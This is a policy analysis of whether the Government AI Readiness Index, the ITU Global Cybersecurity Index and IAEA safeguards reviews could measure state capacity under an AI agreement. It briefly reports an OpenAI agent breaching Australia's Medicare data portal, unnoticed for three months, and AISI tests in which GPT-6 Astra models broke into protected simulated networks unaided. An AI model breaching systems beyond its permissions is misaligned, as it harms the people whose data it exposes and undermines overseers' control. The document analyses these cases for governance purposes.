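Nigeria leads Slovakia by almost seven points in the unweighted mean of all six pillars, but trails by more than four if Policy Capacity is left out. The unweighted means exaggerate the effect somewhat, because Policy Capacity probably counts for only a tenth of the published total. The order still reverses under the inferred weights, with Nigeria ahead by 50.8 to 48.6 when the pillar is included and behind by 47.5 to 51.8 when it is not. If an AI agreement admitted states that scored at least 50, Nigeria would qualify and Slovakia would not, because of a pillar that mostly records plans.

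These figures don't show that Slovakia is the better candidate, because the two countries' inspectors could still be equally good or equally poor. Part of Slovakia's lead on the other pillars comes from infrastructure, which again is a measure of how much there is to inspect. Nigeria's plans may also turn into working offices, and its government has already launched an AI Scaling Hub.

### Wrong scores in December

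The edition Oxford Insights published in December 2025 contained incorrect scores and rankings, and a new version replaced it in January 2026. A footnote to the new rankings discloses the error but not its cause.

The correction moved some countries several places. *Philippines improves seven spots in Government AI Readiness Index* (Cruz, 2025) reported the December result, which ranked the Philippines 49th and Taiwan 26th. The corrected table ranks them 43rd and 31st. In December, South Korea was 8th and China 6th, which Asia Business Daily's *Policy Leadership but Infrastructure Falls Short... Korea's AI Readiness Overtaken by China* (2025) took as a sign that South Korea was losing ground to China. Within weeks, the correction put South Korea 5th and China 8th, contradicting the headline.

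Türkiye's case would worry a treaty lawyer most. *Türkiye strengthens global AI readiness ranking* (Shiraliyeva, 2026) reports that the country ranked 48th in December, with 58.10 points. The correction raised its score to 58.91 but lowered its rank to 53rd, because other countries gained more. If an agreement had admitted only the top 50, Türkiye would have qualified in December but not in January, despite a higher score and no change in its government.

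The errors seem to have been outside the document-based part of the index. For both Türkiye and South Korea, the scores for Policy Capacity and Public Sector Adoption stayed the same, while those for AI Infrastructure, Development and Diffusion, and Resilience changed. South Korea's infrastructure score rose from 63.37 to 68.21. Errors in these scores are unfortunate because compute and risk monitoring are the parts of the index most closely related to verification.

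The January version also has inconsistencies. Its text still lists the Philippines as rising seven places, which matches the December rank, but the January rank of 43rd would be a rise of thirteen. It also ranks Australia 9th and Canada 12th, although it gives Australia a lower total (73.11) than Canada (74.66). Applying the inferred weights to Australia's pillar scores gives 75.73, which fits 9th place, so 73.11 is probably left over from an earlier version.

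Corrections are normal in work of this size, and the publisher deserves credit for admitting the fault and releasing new data. *Government AI Readiness Index 2023* (Hankins, Fuentes Nettel and colleagues, 2023) also needed a second version two weeks after the first, with what it calls minor corrections. A footnote is enough for a league table, but a government that lost access to chips because of a wrong score would expect an explanation and a right of appeal.

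### The score for China

The index has a different weakness in its ranking of China, the country that matters most to an AI agreement after the United States. Iida and colleagues write that China's position "likely understates its true capabilities." They attribute this to limited transparency about government projects, restricted access to data on how AI is used, and a technology industry that operates largely apart from Western platforms and standards.

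This problem dates back to at least 2019, when China ranked 20th. Oxford Insights' *Government AI Readiness Index* (2019) attributed that rank largely to missing data and noted that Chinese authorities were already using AI in public services. In the current edition, China scores 74.67 for Development and Diffusion, second only to the United States, but 49.02 for Public Sector Adoption, about the same as Nigeria. The adoption score is hard to believe as a measure of what the Chinese state can do.

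China rose from 23rd in 2024 to 8th in 2025. Iida and colleagues attribute the rise to growing evidence about the country, but they also changed the index's central question and replaced its 40 indicators with 69. Nobody can tell from the ranks alone how much of the rise came from changes in China rather than changes in the method.

China may well have excellent records of its data centres and publish none of them. A low score caused by missing data would then suggest that China needs training, when other members need it to grant access.

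### The Medicare breach in Australia

Australia should be a good test case for the countries at the top of the index. It ranks 9th overall, with a perfect score for Policy Capacity and the world's fourth-highest score for Resilience, 82.94. It belongs to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and has set up its own institute.

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks with little supervision, breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable" (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, November 2026).

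Three months is very slow for incident reporting, but it would be unfair to blame the Australian state for all of the delay, because OpenAI also controlled the information. Officials cannot pass on a report they have not received, and OpenAI was an American company whose records were outside their reach. Better monitoring of the portal might have revealed the intrusion without OpenAI's help, but the delay alone does not show that. There is also no comparison with other countries. Denmark and France score higher for Resilience and might have waited just as long, and a government near the bottom of the ranking might never have found out.

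The case shows that a government can have one of the world's best Resilience scores and still depend on a foreign company to tell it about an attack on its citizens' health data. An assessor interested in verification would have asked whether Australian law required foreign developers to report such incidents, how quickly, and what happened to those that did not. The pillar's definition refers to monitoring and preparing for risks, which a government can do without the power to require reports or penalise developers that fail to make them.

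### The case for the index on its own terms

Oxford Insights never offered the index as a test of treaty compliance, and most of these complaints matter only if someone proposes to use it as one. Iida and colleagues describe their framework as the set of things a government should think about if it wants its public to benefit from AI. They also say that there are many routes to readiness, such as binding laws or voluntary programmes, and that the index should recognise both. If the aim is public benefit, it makes sense to count strategies, skills and computing power together, because a country that wants better hospitals may well need all of them, while a chip register would do little for its patients.

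The separate scores can also be useful to the governments concerned. In the 2023 edition, the Philippines had perfect marks for vision and for privacy law, but its infrastructure and human capital scores fell. *What is the “Government AI Readiness Index”?*, from the Philippine research institute PIDS, describes a study that used those results to recommend faster broadband, more data centres and more training in AI skills. This advice is sensible, and it addresses weaknesses that the total score alone does not show.

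Oxford Insights plans to refine its approach in 2026 and has invited countries to submit evidence of their work. That would add an element of self-assessment, which has advantages but tends to introduce bias. The firm also advises governments on AI, so some of the states it scores may be its clients. There is no sign that this has affected any score. It hardly matters when the index serves as a guide to good policy, but it would matter if the same score were used to decide who could buy chips.

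## What the ITU Global Cybersecurity Index measures

A state that carried out an AI agreement would have to protect its chip register, developers' reports and inspectors' notes from theft. Its companies would hold model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, and a thief who copied them could run the model on undeclared chips. An intruder might also edit the chip register to hide the fact that chips were missing. Other members would hesitate to share information with a government that could not protect it.

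Attackers' tools are improving quickly. In April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported that a model had completed the institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network for the first time. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that by December two OpenAI models had broken into a much better protected network without human help, succeeding in every completed run. The models ran without their usual safeguards, so the public versions should be less dangerous. Even so, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said organisations must reassess their resilience (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

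Criminals may soon have similar tools. In July, AISI found that models anyone can download were four to seven months behind the best closed models on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months in 2025. AISI cautions that downloadable models may not repeat the most recent jumps in ability.

The Global Cybersecurity Index rates governments' commitment to defending against cyberattacks. ITU first published it in 2015. The fifth and latest edition, *Global Cybersecurity Index 2024* (2024), covers ITU's 193 member states and the State of Palestine. Taiwan is not a member, so the index leaves it out.

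### From questionnaire to tier

The index has five pillars, each worth 20 points. The legal pillar covers laws on cybercrime and data protection, and the technical pillar covers incident response teams and security standards. The organisational pillar covers national strategies and agencies. The capacity development pillar includes training, education and public awareness campaigns, and the cooperation pillar includes treaties and partnerships with companies. The pillars contain 20 indicators and 83 questions, one of which is unscored.

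The index is mostly self-assessment. ITU asks each government to name a focal point, an official who gathers answers from its ministries. For the 2024 edition, 172 governments named one and 152 submitted a questionnaire. ITU staff researched the other 42 countries from public sources, sent each government a draft to correct, and scored the draft as it stood if the government did not reply.

A government's focal point answers each question with yes, partial or no, which earns 1, 0.5 or 0. *Global Cybersecurity Index*, ITU's reference model for the edition, explains that fixed answers are meant to remove opinion, since the respondent only confirms whether a measure is present. The focal point also supplies evidence, such as a link, a document or a photograph. ITU staff check that the evidence fits the question, and they award zero if the government sends nothing and they can find nothing themselves.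 The government then sees the checked answers and can contest them with new evidence before approving the final version.

A panel of 140 experts recommended the weights. Each expert received a budget of points to divide among the questions in a group, and ITU averaged the results. According to ITU's *Global Cybersecurity Index 2024 Frequently Asked Questions* (2024), about 90 per cent of the experts came from governments, 6 per cent from academia, and 2 per cent each from civil society and the private sector. Government officials largely decided how much each part of a government's work should count. ITU withheld the weights from countries during data collection so that the weights would not influence their answers.

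If *q* is the mark for a question and *w* its weight, and the weights in a pillar add up to 1, the pillar score is

20 × (*w*₁*q*₁ + *w*₂*q*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*q*ₙ).

ITU adds the five pillar scores to get a total out of 100. A state with full marks on four pillars and none on the technical pillar would score 80, even though it had no incident response team. A state with every measure in progress and none complete would score 50. ITU acknowledges that strength in one area can make up for weakness in another, and says it chose this method because it is easier to understand.

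The total places each country in one of five tiers.

| Tier | Score | Countries | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, Role-modelling | 95–100 | 46 | Australia, Bangladesh, Tanzania, United States |
| 2, Advancing | 85 to below 95 | 29 | Canada, China, Israel, Togo |
| 3, Establishing | 55 to below 85 | 49 | Costa Rica, Libya, New Zealand, Ukraine |
| 4, Evolving | 20 to below 55 | 56 | Argentina, Liechtenstein, Somalia |
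| 5, Building | 0 to below 20 | 14 | Maldives, North Korea, Vatican |

Earlier editions of the index ranked countries. In 2022, member states told ITU in two resolutions to use tiers instead. ITU's stated reason for the change is that the gaps between countries can be very small and the scores contain some error. Its expert group proposed two designs. One used fixed score thresholds, and the other put a fixed share of countries in each tier, so that the top tenth would always form Tier 1. ITU's managers chose the fixed thresholds.

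Under fixed thresholds, a state's tier depends only on its own score, as an AI agreement would need. The drawback is that the top tier fills up. Tier 1 had 46 countries in 2024, but would have had 30 based on scores from the previous edition. The resolutions did not end ranking, because the scores are still public. The e-Governance Academy, an Estonian organisation that has its own cybersecurity index, ranks the countries by their ITU scores on its website and acknowledges in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that ITU does not endorse this.

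The tiers make more sense as a count of how many of the listed measures each government has documented than as a guide to security. Bangladesh is in a higher tier than Israel, and New Zealand is in the same tier as Libya, but few specialists would expect Bangladesh to be harder to attack than Israel or New Zealand's defences to resemble Libya's.

### Three questions and the evidence they require

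The first scored question is whether the country has a law in force against illegal access to devices, computer systems and data. According to the French version of the questionnaire, ITU's *Indice mondial de cybersécurité*, a bill or a law not yet in force cannot earn the full mark. A link to a current statute would be enough to earn it. This is a fair test of whether the law exists, but it does not measure enforcement, so a country whose police have never opened a case under the law gets the same mark as one that regularly prosecutes hackers.

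ITU also asks whether the country has a fully operational national incident response team, and sets seven conditions for one. The team needs an approved structure, trained staff, secure premises, detailed procedures, suitable technology and working links with its main partners. It must also serve its clients effectively and efficiently.

These conditions nearly define working capacity, but ITU requires much less evidence than it would need to show that they are met. It requires only one supporting document, link, video or photograph for full marks, and its staff verify answers by reading what they receive. A founding decree alone should not satisfy all seven conditions, but a detailed web page describing the team's staff, procedures and services plausibly could, even if nobody answered the team's phone at night.

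The number of teams also differs by source. ITU found an operational national team in 46 per cent of low-income countries. The World Bank puts 26 countries in that group, so ITU's figure implies about a dozen teams. The bank's World Development Report, as cited by Amandeep Singh Gill, counts six. The two counts may use different definitions, and some teams may have started work between them. But the parties to an AI agreement would need to know which teams could handle an incident, and neither count provides that information.

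A third question is whether the national team regularly organises cyber exercises, in which participants practise responding to a simulated attack. A report or photograph of a recent exercise would be suitable evidence. The mark does not depend on how the participants performed, so a team that took two days to notice the simulated intruder could get as much credit as one that took ten minutes. The detection time would be the most useful part of the record for verification.

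Other questions are closer to the duties of an AI agreement, though none of the 20 indicators concerns AI chips or international inspectors. Governments get marks for requiring security audits of ministries and their contractors, which would help protect inspection data. They also get marks for requiring private companies to report data breaches, but ITU found that some of these laws do not clearly state how soon a company must give notice. A law without a deadline would be little help to a government that had to tell other members of the agreement about a stolen model within hours.

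### ITU's caveats and the case for the index

ITU states in its guidance for the 2024 edition that scores do not indicate "how cybersecure a country is" or how effective its measures are. The legal pillar records whether laws exist, but not how authorities apply them. Even comparing laws is difficult, because a decree that courts enforce strictly in one country may have little force in another.

Some of ITU's own findings show gaps between countries' documents and their practice. ITU counted 132 countries with a national cybersecurity strategy, but only 85 of these strategies included an action plan and covered critical infrastructure, stakeholder engagement and management of the strategy over its life. Nineteen countries with both a strategy and an action plan had not carried out a national cybersecurity audit. While checking answers, ITU also found that many countries had joined, or were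 joining, international agreements that their own focal points, the officials responsible for reporting them, did not know about. Agreements unknown to these officials are unlikely to help much in an emergency.

Outsiders cannot examine the evidence behind a score. ITU shares a government's documents only with its own team and consultants, and does not allow one country to dispute another's documents or score. These rules are sensible because some of the documents are internal drafts, some may describe defences that an attacker would like to understand, and confidentiality makes governments more willing to take part. But members of an AI agreement would rely on each other's assessments for their own safety. If one member claimed to have a working incident team but had failed to answer three urgent messages, the others would want somewhere to submit those messages as evidence.

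The index can still be well defended as a measure of commitment, which is what ITU designed it to be. It covers laws, teams and training programmes, which a government can decide to create. A count of cyberattacks would be a poor substitute because a government cannot decide how many criminals attack it, and the count would reflect how attractive the target is as well as how hard the government has worked.

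The checking also improves on self-reporting alone. According to the index's home page, ITU's *Global Cybersecurity Index*, the material reviewed for the 2024 edition came to more than 30,000 links and 1,000 PDF files. That is over 150 links per country, or nearly two for each question. A government cannot simply answer yes to every question. Checking can also correct answers that are too modest, as the discovery of the forgotten agreements shows.

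The pillar scores help to direct assistance. On average, countries are strongest on legal measures and weakest on technical measures and capacity development, so another model law would probably do less good than training an incident team. ITU offers help to countries that want higher scores. For an AI agreement, if a state's score were very low, it would be reasonable to ask whether that state could keep inspection data safe. A high score would justify moving on to a practical test but could not replace it.

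### Costa Rica and Ukraine in 2022

Costa Rica and Ukraine both faced severe cyberattacks in 2022. In the 2020 edition of the index, the latest at the time, Costa Rica scored about 67 out of 100 and Ukraine about 66. Both scores would fall in Tier 3 under the present thresholds.

The index gives marks for having a national incident response team and a cybersecurity strategy. Costa Rica had created a team in 2012 and adopted a strategy in 2017, but these did not keep attackers out of essential systems in 2022. In April of that year the ransomware gang Conti broke into the finance ministry and then into other agencies. The government shut down its tax and customs systems, which disrupted trade. President Rodrigo Chaves took office on 8 May and declared a national emergency. At the end of the month another gang, Hive, attacked the social security fund, which runs the public hospitals, and medical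 staff lost access to digital patient records.

Ukraine faced a more powerful attacker. Around the time of the invasion in February 2022, Russian hackers erased data at Ukrainian organisations and disrupted a satellite network that the country's military used. Most government services still kept running. Shortly before the invasion, parliament had changed the law so that ministries could move data to cloud servers abroad. In April 2022, Ukrainian specialists and the security company ESET stopped an attempt to cut off electricity. There were also serious failures, including a December 2023 attack that shut down Kyivstar, a mobile operator with about 24 million customers.

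An agreement that used the index to sort its members in 2022 would have treated these two countries as equals. Much of Ukraine's advantage probably came from experience and allies. Its specialists had been dealing with Russian attacks on the power grid since 2015, and foreign governments and companies, including Microsoft, helped a great deal during the war. The index gives marks for exercises and cooperation agreements, but a partner that sends engineers overnight counts no more than one that sends no practical help. ITU placed both countries in Tier 3 in 2024, after Ukraine had spent two years defending its networks in a major war.

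Two cases support only a modest conclusion. Costa Rica and Ukraine are well known because their crises were dramatic, while the many countries with similar scores and uneventful years attract no attention. A gang seeking money also tests a government differently from an army trying to disable it. Costa Rica might have suffered more without its incident team, and Ukraine might have done much worse without foreign help. The *GCI FAQ* for the 2020 edition contained the same warning about what scores do not indicate, so ITU had not promised that either country was safe. The cases do show that two states with nearly identical scores can differ greatly in what they do under attack, and the parties to an AI agreement would need to know about that difference.

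A place in Tier 1 would not show that a state can meet the duties of an AI agreement either. Australia was in Tier 1 throughout the months when its government did not know about the Medicare breach.

### The sixth edition

ITU is collecting answers for the next edition from August to December 2026 and will check them until June 2027, according to its *Invitation to participate in the sixth edition of the Global Cybersecurity Index* (2026). It tentatively plans to publish the report in late 2027, when the oldest answers will be more than a year old. AI models progressed from AISI's weakly defended network to its hardest one in only eight months.

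ITU will largely repeat its earlier process, using tiers and taking advice from an expert group, but this time it plans to publish the average weights on its website. Each focal point will have two weeks to approve or contest the checked answers, and ITU will treat silence as consent. Answers that arrive after the deadline will count towards the seventh edition.

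## How the IAEA assesses national nuclear safeguards systems

The IAEA sends people to visit the national offices that keep track of nuclear material, but it does not score them. These offices are probably the closest existing equivalents of the ones an AI agreement would need. Oxford Insights and ITU, by contrast, score regulators without sending anyone to watch them at work.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires states without nuclear weapons to conclude a comprehensive safeguards agreement, under which the IAEA verifies that all their nuclear material stays in peaceful use. The agreement also requires each state to maintain a state system of accounting for and control of nuclear material (SSAC). Aparo, Derrough and colleagues (2021) explain in *The IAEA Comprehensive Capacity-building Initiative For SSACs And SRAs (COMPASS)* that the state has to create a responsible authority, give it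 legal powers and resources, and set up procedures to account for the material.

According to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025), 191 states had safeguards agreements in force in June 2025. About half of them have a small quantities protocol, which suspends most of the detailed procedures for states with little or no nuclear material. The original version of this protocol also suspended the state's first report on its material and the IAEA's right to carry out checks, and the IAEA says it can no longer draw a conclusion about the 13 states that still use that version. An AI agreement that gave light duties to states with few chips would still have to require a first report and allow checks.

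### Accounting for nuclear material

An SSAC resembles stock control in a warehouse. The regulator divides each plant into areas, and the operator measures what enters each area, what leaves it and what remains. At the end of the period the operator takes a physical inventory and calculates:

unaccounted-for material = opening stock + receipts − removals − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 40 kg, ships 35 kg and finds 104.2 kg at the closing inventory. The unaccounted-for material is 100 + 40 − 35 − 104.2 = 0.8 kg. Someone may have stolen it, or it may be stuck in the pipes. Or there may be no missing material, because every figure comes from an imperfect instrument.

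The measurement error determines which explanation is plausible. Suppose each of the four measurements has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1 per cent. The standard deviations are then 1, 0.4, 0.35 and 1.04 kg, which combine to √(1² + 0.4² + 0.35² + 1.04²), or about 1.54 kg. A plant that had lost nothing would show a shortfall of 0.8 kg or more about 30 per cent of the time. If the instruments were ten times more precise, chance would produce such a shortfall only about once in ten million balances, and the regulator should start an investigation immediately.

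Poor instruments also make theft harder to detect. With random errors of 1 per cent, a regulator who wanted false alarms in only 5 per cent of balances would have to ignore any shortfall below about 2.5 kg. A theft of 2 kg would then go unnoticed more than six times in ten. Scales can also drift. If the plant's scale read 0.8 per cent low at the closing inventory, 105 kg would appear as roughly 104.2 kg, which would explain the whole gap.

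In its guidelines for reviewing national systems, the IAEA (2021) therefore expects the regulator not only to collect totals but also to set limits for unaccounted-for material and measurement uncertainty, prescribe what happens when a plant exceeds them, and make operators recalibrate their instruments. The IAEA also routinely evaluates the material balances of every plant that handles more than one "significant quantity" of material in loose form, such as powder or liquid. For plutonium, a significant quantity is 8 kg, roughly enough for a bomb. Sealed fuel assemblies are easier to account for because staff can count them and read their serial numbers, and AI chips would be more like fuel assemblies than like powder.

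### A mission from request to follow-up

The IAEA Safeguards and SSAC Advisory Service (ISSAS), which began in 2004, is a peer review of a state's accounting system. Any state with a safeguards agreement can ask for one, and the IAEA encourages governments to apply a year ahead. Six to nine months before the mission, the team leader normally visits to agree on the scope, the sites and the information that must stay confidential.

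Officials then write a self-assessment that explains, in three or four pages for each area under review, how their system meets the expected conditions. They also list the gaps and describe what they are doing about each one, including budgets, staffing and training. The team receives the self-assessment and the relevant laws, regulations and procedures at least two months before its visit.

The team has perhaps four to seven members, a mix of IAEA staff and outside experts. It typically includes a safeguards inspector from a section that does not inspect the host country. Over three to seven working days, the team reads documents and interviews staff at the national authority and at nuclear sites. Its report does not attribute opinions to individuals. The team also spends a substantial part of the visit watching people work, for example during a national inspection or while an operator prepares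 a report.

The government gets a draft report about a month after the mission. It has another month to correct facts, but it cannot negotiate away the recommendations. The final report is due within three months of the mission. It goes to the authorities concerned, the contributors and the relevant IAEA staff, and the host decides whether anyone else may read it. An action plan sets targets and due dates, and the IAEA tracks progress. The guidelines are inconsistent about follow-up missions. One passage reserves them for exceptional cases, while another says they typically take place two to four years after the first mission.

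The guidelines include sample questions for reviewers. One is whether the national authority keeps "a record of all nuclear material (showing types, amounts and locations)". Another is whether there are rules for determining quantities received, shipped or lost, and the next is "Are they customarily followed?" The review team also asks a plant to describe its "internal procedures/instructions for provision of access to State/IAEA inspectors".

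Few of the guidelines' other questions are about whether people follow the rules. The chapter on accounting covers twelve topics, from record-keeping to international transfers, and for all twelve the only documents it lists for review are laws, regulations and regulatory guides. Most of its questions are about which regulation requires a given step. A government with well-drafted rules but no staff to apply them could answer these nearly as easily as ITU's questionnaire. The guidelines warn reviewers not to treat the questions as a yes/no checklist, and they include questions about whether the system functions as designed at individual plants. But the service's advantage over an index comes almost entirely from the days reviewers spend on site.

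By October 2021 the IAEA had carried out 24 missions in 23 countries to assess national safeguards systems. In 2022 Bangladesh hosted the first mission to use the new self-assessment, as Yamada reports in *Fulfilling safeguards obligations with IAEA assistance*. The IAEA then reviewed Bolivia and Cameroon between July 2024 and June 2025, bringing the total to at least 27 missions in about two decades. By comparison, a single edition of the ITU's index covered 194 countries.

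Those 27 missions also went only to governments that asked for them, and a government with something to hide would be less likely to ask. Tajikistan, for example, wanted help with duties it had taken on in 2004. In *Working together to meet safeguards obligations*, Mutluer quotes the head of its nuclear agency as saying that the mission helped the agency understand what safeguards require, and Tajikistan now shares its experience with neighbouring countries. This praise, published in the IAEA's own magazine, suggests that officials found the visit useful, but it is weak evidence that the accounts became more accurate.

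### eSARIS and COMPASS

ISSAS covers safeguards, which are meant to stop a state from diverting nuclear material to weapons, while the eSARIS questionnaire covers safety, meaning the prevention of accidents and harm from radiation. National regulators fill in eSARIS online to compare their laws and institutions with the IAEA's safety standards, so even perfect answers would reveal very little about whether a country could find missing plutonium. They often complete it before a visit by the Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS), a peer review for safety regulators. The IAEA's *Updated Self-assessment Tool Helps Countries Strengthen Nuclear and Radiation Safety* reports that the agency has cut the number of questions after feedback from users.

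COMPASS is an assistance programme in which the IAEA and a state first assess the state's needs in six areas, including law, accounting, trade controls and inspections. They then agree on a package that may contain software, equipment, training or legal help. The IAEA's *COMPASS* page lists seven countries in the pilot, including Jordan, Rwanda and Saudi Arabia. The first regular cycle began in 2024 with Bangladesh, Bolivia, Cameroon and Ghana, and the agency had completed it by November 2026, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

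In the year to June 2025, COMPASS delivered 20 activities, including two reviews of regulations, two national training courses and one mock inspection. The mock inspection is the most interesting of these for an AI agreement because it tests whether officials can give inspectors access and produce the right records while being observed, which a well-written procedure does not ensure. The IAEA's report does not give the result of the exercise.

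### Reviews without rankings

An ISSAS team writes recommendations, suggestions and notes on good practice. It awards no points, so a strong law cannot make up for a broken weighing scale, and ministers have no ranking to try to improve. The IAEA discourages others from creating one. Its *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) to Japan* (2007) warns, in a notice before the main text, against comparing the number of recommendations in different countries' reports. This is sensible, because a long list may only mean that the review was broad or the officials were frank. The disadvantage is that nobody can use the reviews to decide which of fifty states needs attention first.

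The second difference from the published indices is that an ISSAS team can observe the work directly. The team can watch an operator weigh nuclear material and then compare the result with the accounting records, whereas ITU will accept a photograph of a cyber exercise. The visit is still a limited test, because the state chooses which organisations and sites the team sees and knows the date months ahead.

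The timing also differs, because states take on their obligations first and the IAEA reviews their capacity later, if they ask. Timor-Leste's safeguards agreement came into force in the year to June 2025, and the IAEA's Board of Governors approved agreements for Equatorial Guinea and Somalia. Somalia is in the fourth of ITU's five cybersecurity tiers, and an entry test based on administrative capacity might well have kept it out. Under the IAEA's approach, it can accept the rules and then get help carrying them out.

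The drawback is that a state is bound for a time by duties it cannot perform. This matters little while the state has almost no nuclear material. It would be more worrying under an AI agreement, because a company could ship several thousand chips to a new member long before that member had hired anyone to register them.

The IAEA estimates what states are technically capable of, and a high estimate brings more inspections. Its analysts work out how quickly a state could obtain material for a weapon by each possible route. Routes that take less time and involve more sensitive material get more frequent and intensive checks. A good national accounting system can lighten inspections. According to an early article in the IAEA's *Bulletin*, their number, length and intensity would depend partly on how efficient the national system was. The agency thus assesses a state's ability to break the rules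 separately from its ability to account for its material. The Government AI Readiness Index combines the two, because computing power and regulation both raise a country's score.

Restricting the reports makes it easier for officials to be honest. They can admit, for example, that nobody has reconciled the accounts for months, and expect that the admission won't reach the press or a hostile neighbour. The protection is incomplete, however, because the IAEA also inspects the country, and the IAEA staff member who handles the country's safeguards helps to follow up the action plan.

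Other states cannot read a restricted report unless the host state releases it. They can accept this in the nuclear field because the IAEA reaches separate conclusions about compliance and reports on them to its members. If an AI agreement had confidential reviews and no inspectorate, each member would have to trust that the others had the capacity to meet their duties.

### How the IAEA judges compliance

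The guidelines state that an ISSAS mission "is not a safeguards inspection". Finding that a country's accounting office is well run does not establish that the country is keeping to its agreement. The IAEA judges that by combining three streams of information, described in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026): declarations from states, evidence the IAEA collects through inspections and other field work, and material its analysts add, such as news reports, trade data and information from other governments.

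The method depends on comparing these streams of information, which the IAEA does roughly once a year for each state. If a state declares a building as a warehouse but a satellite image shows heavy power lines running into it, the discrepancy needs an explanation. Xinhua reports that in 2025 the agency carried out nearly 3,000 verifications in the field, collected nearly 1,000 samples and acquired more than 2,800 commercial satellite images.

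These comparisons matter because accounts with no errors can still leave out an entire site. Between 1991 and 1993, the Board asked the agency to verify that declarations were complete as well as correct, according to the IAEA (2013). The IAEA's *Strengthening of the Safeguards System* (1992) described the main aim of the reforms as improving the agency's ability to detect and get access to undeclared activities.

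Lack of skill is an unlikely explanation for Iran's safeguards problems, because the country has built and run enrichment plants, which are among the most demanding installations in the nuclear industry. In *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), the IAEA assessed that three undeclared locations had been part of an undeclared, structured nuclear programme until the early 2000s, and reported that Iran had still not given technically credible explanations for the nuclear material and activities there. A peer review of Iran's accounting office might still have found competent staff and orderly records for every declared plant.

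The more recent dispute is about access. In a Board document, the IAEA (2026) noted that inspectors had been unable to verify Iran's previously declared enriched uranium for nearly a year. It treated this as a compliance problem, which a training course would not solve.

### Japan's regulator before Fukushima

Peer review had one very public test in 2007, when Japan invited an IRRS team to examine the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), which regulated the country's nuclear power plants. Because the review covered safety, the case provides evidence about using visiting experts as a method but little about Japan's accounting for nuclear material.

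The team included ten experts from nine countries, most of them senior regulators. After a preparatory visit in February, it spent six days in Japan in June. Its members read NISA's self-assessment, interviewed staff and watched an inspection at a power plant. The IAEA reported that Japan had a comprehensive legal framework for nuclear safety and that NISA had thoroughly investigated major events at plants. It also listed NISA's programme for managing its relationships as a good practice, calling it "well-structured and comprehensive". The team recommended clearer roles for NISA and a second safety body, better staff planning, and frank but formal relations with industry.

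In March 2011 a tsunami knocked out the power supply at the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three reactors melted down. Japan's parliament set up its first independent commission, the Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission (2012), which held 900 hours of hearings and made nine trips to nuclear plants. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *A manmade accident*, the commission found "regulatory capture", meaning that the regulator, NISA, had come to serve TEPCO, the company that ran the plant, instead of controlling it.

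The visiting experts had seen part of the problem, since they told NISA to keep its dealings with industry formal. Yet they also praised how NISA managed its relationships, and four years later its relationship with a powerful company turned out to be its gravest weakness. Six days of interviews, mostly with the regulator's own staff, are unlikely to expose deference to a company, because deference shows up mainly in orders the regulator doesn't give and fines it doesn't impose. The commission also had hindsight, since it knew which plant had failed and whose decisions to examine.

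NISA was not quite a paper institution, because its inspectors did inspect plants. It had laws, staff and procedures but lacked independence from the industry. A review of those three things could easily miss this, which is one more reason to ask states, under an AI agreement, for closed cases in which a well-connected company was at fault.

Japan also failed to act on some of what the reviewers noticed. When another IAEA team criticised the country's inspection system in 2016, a Japanese regulator who had assisted the team said that the 2007 mission had raised the same issue and Japan had never taken action (Associated Press, *IAEA: Japan nuclear regulation should improve skills, law*, 2016). After the accident, the Atomic Energy Society of Japan complained that the 2007 review had been limited in scope and that the government had not applied for a follow-up. It contrasted this with Sweden,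 where the head of the nuclear regulator took an inadequate safety review seriously, invited outsiders to examine the regulator's abilities and followed their advice.

Japan's case shows that a weakness can remain for nine years after a voluntary review identifies it, because the review team cannot make the host act. These accounts don't show that Japan would have avoided the disaster by following the 2007 recommendations, since a better inspection system might not have led anyone to build a higher sea wall.

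Japan has since replaced NISA and accepted more scrutiny. The IAEA carried out another review from 26 January to 6 February 2026 and sent its report on 6 May. The new regulator posted the report on its website a week later (*2026 IRRS mission report to Japan from IAEA*, 2026). Publication gives journalists and other governments a list of promises to check, which partly substitutes for enforcement.

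### Applying the IAEA's tools to AI

Krawec's study examines verification tools individually and takes no position on whether the world needs an "IAEA for AI". For 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate states, it identifies possible equivalents for AI models and computing hardware. Krawec rates each for technical difficulty, the need for international cooperation, political support and how long it would take to introduce. The paper discusses three of the tools in detail.

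Krawec considers a database of open-source information the most feasible option. The IAEA has one that searches the web for selected keywords and adds new items twice a day. Software tags each item by country and facility and estimates its relevance. Analysts then confirm or discard the items, which takes each analyst between five minutes and an hour a day. An AI version could collect model announcements, patents and shipping records for chips. Independent researchers could build it without permission from any government or company.

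Krawec gives voluntary reporting a medium rating. Some states tell the IAEA about trade in uranium ore concentrate that they are not obliged to declare, or report more often than they must. Krawec suggests that AI developers could similarly publish more about incidents, outside audits and attempts to make their models misbehave. The third tool, an itemised inventory of all nuclear material at a plant, would become a confidential list of the hardware in a data centre. Krawec rates this tool low because no international body has the power to demand such a list.

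These ratings measure how easily someone could start work on a tool today, not how much the tool would contribute to verification. A public database would miss a data centre that nobody had written about. An agreement would need the inventory most, and the obstacle Krawec identifies would largely disappear if states signed an agreement that created such a body. A treaty negotiator might well rank the three tools in the reverse order.

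A larger gap in the comparison is the role of the state. In the nuclear system, plant operators report to a national authority, which checks the figures and reports to the IAEA. In Krawec's versions of voluntary reporting and the inventory, AI companies publish the information themselves or send it directly to an international body. That may be quicker to set up, but it leaves out any counterpart to the SSAC, the national system that an assessment of state capacity would have to examine.

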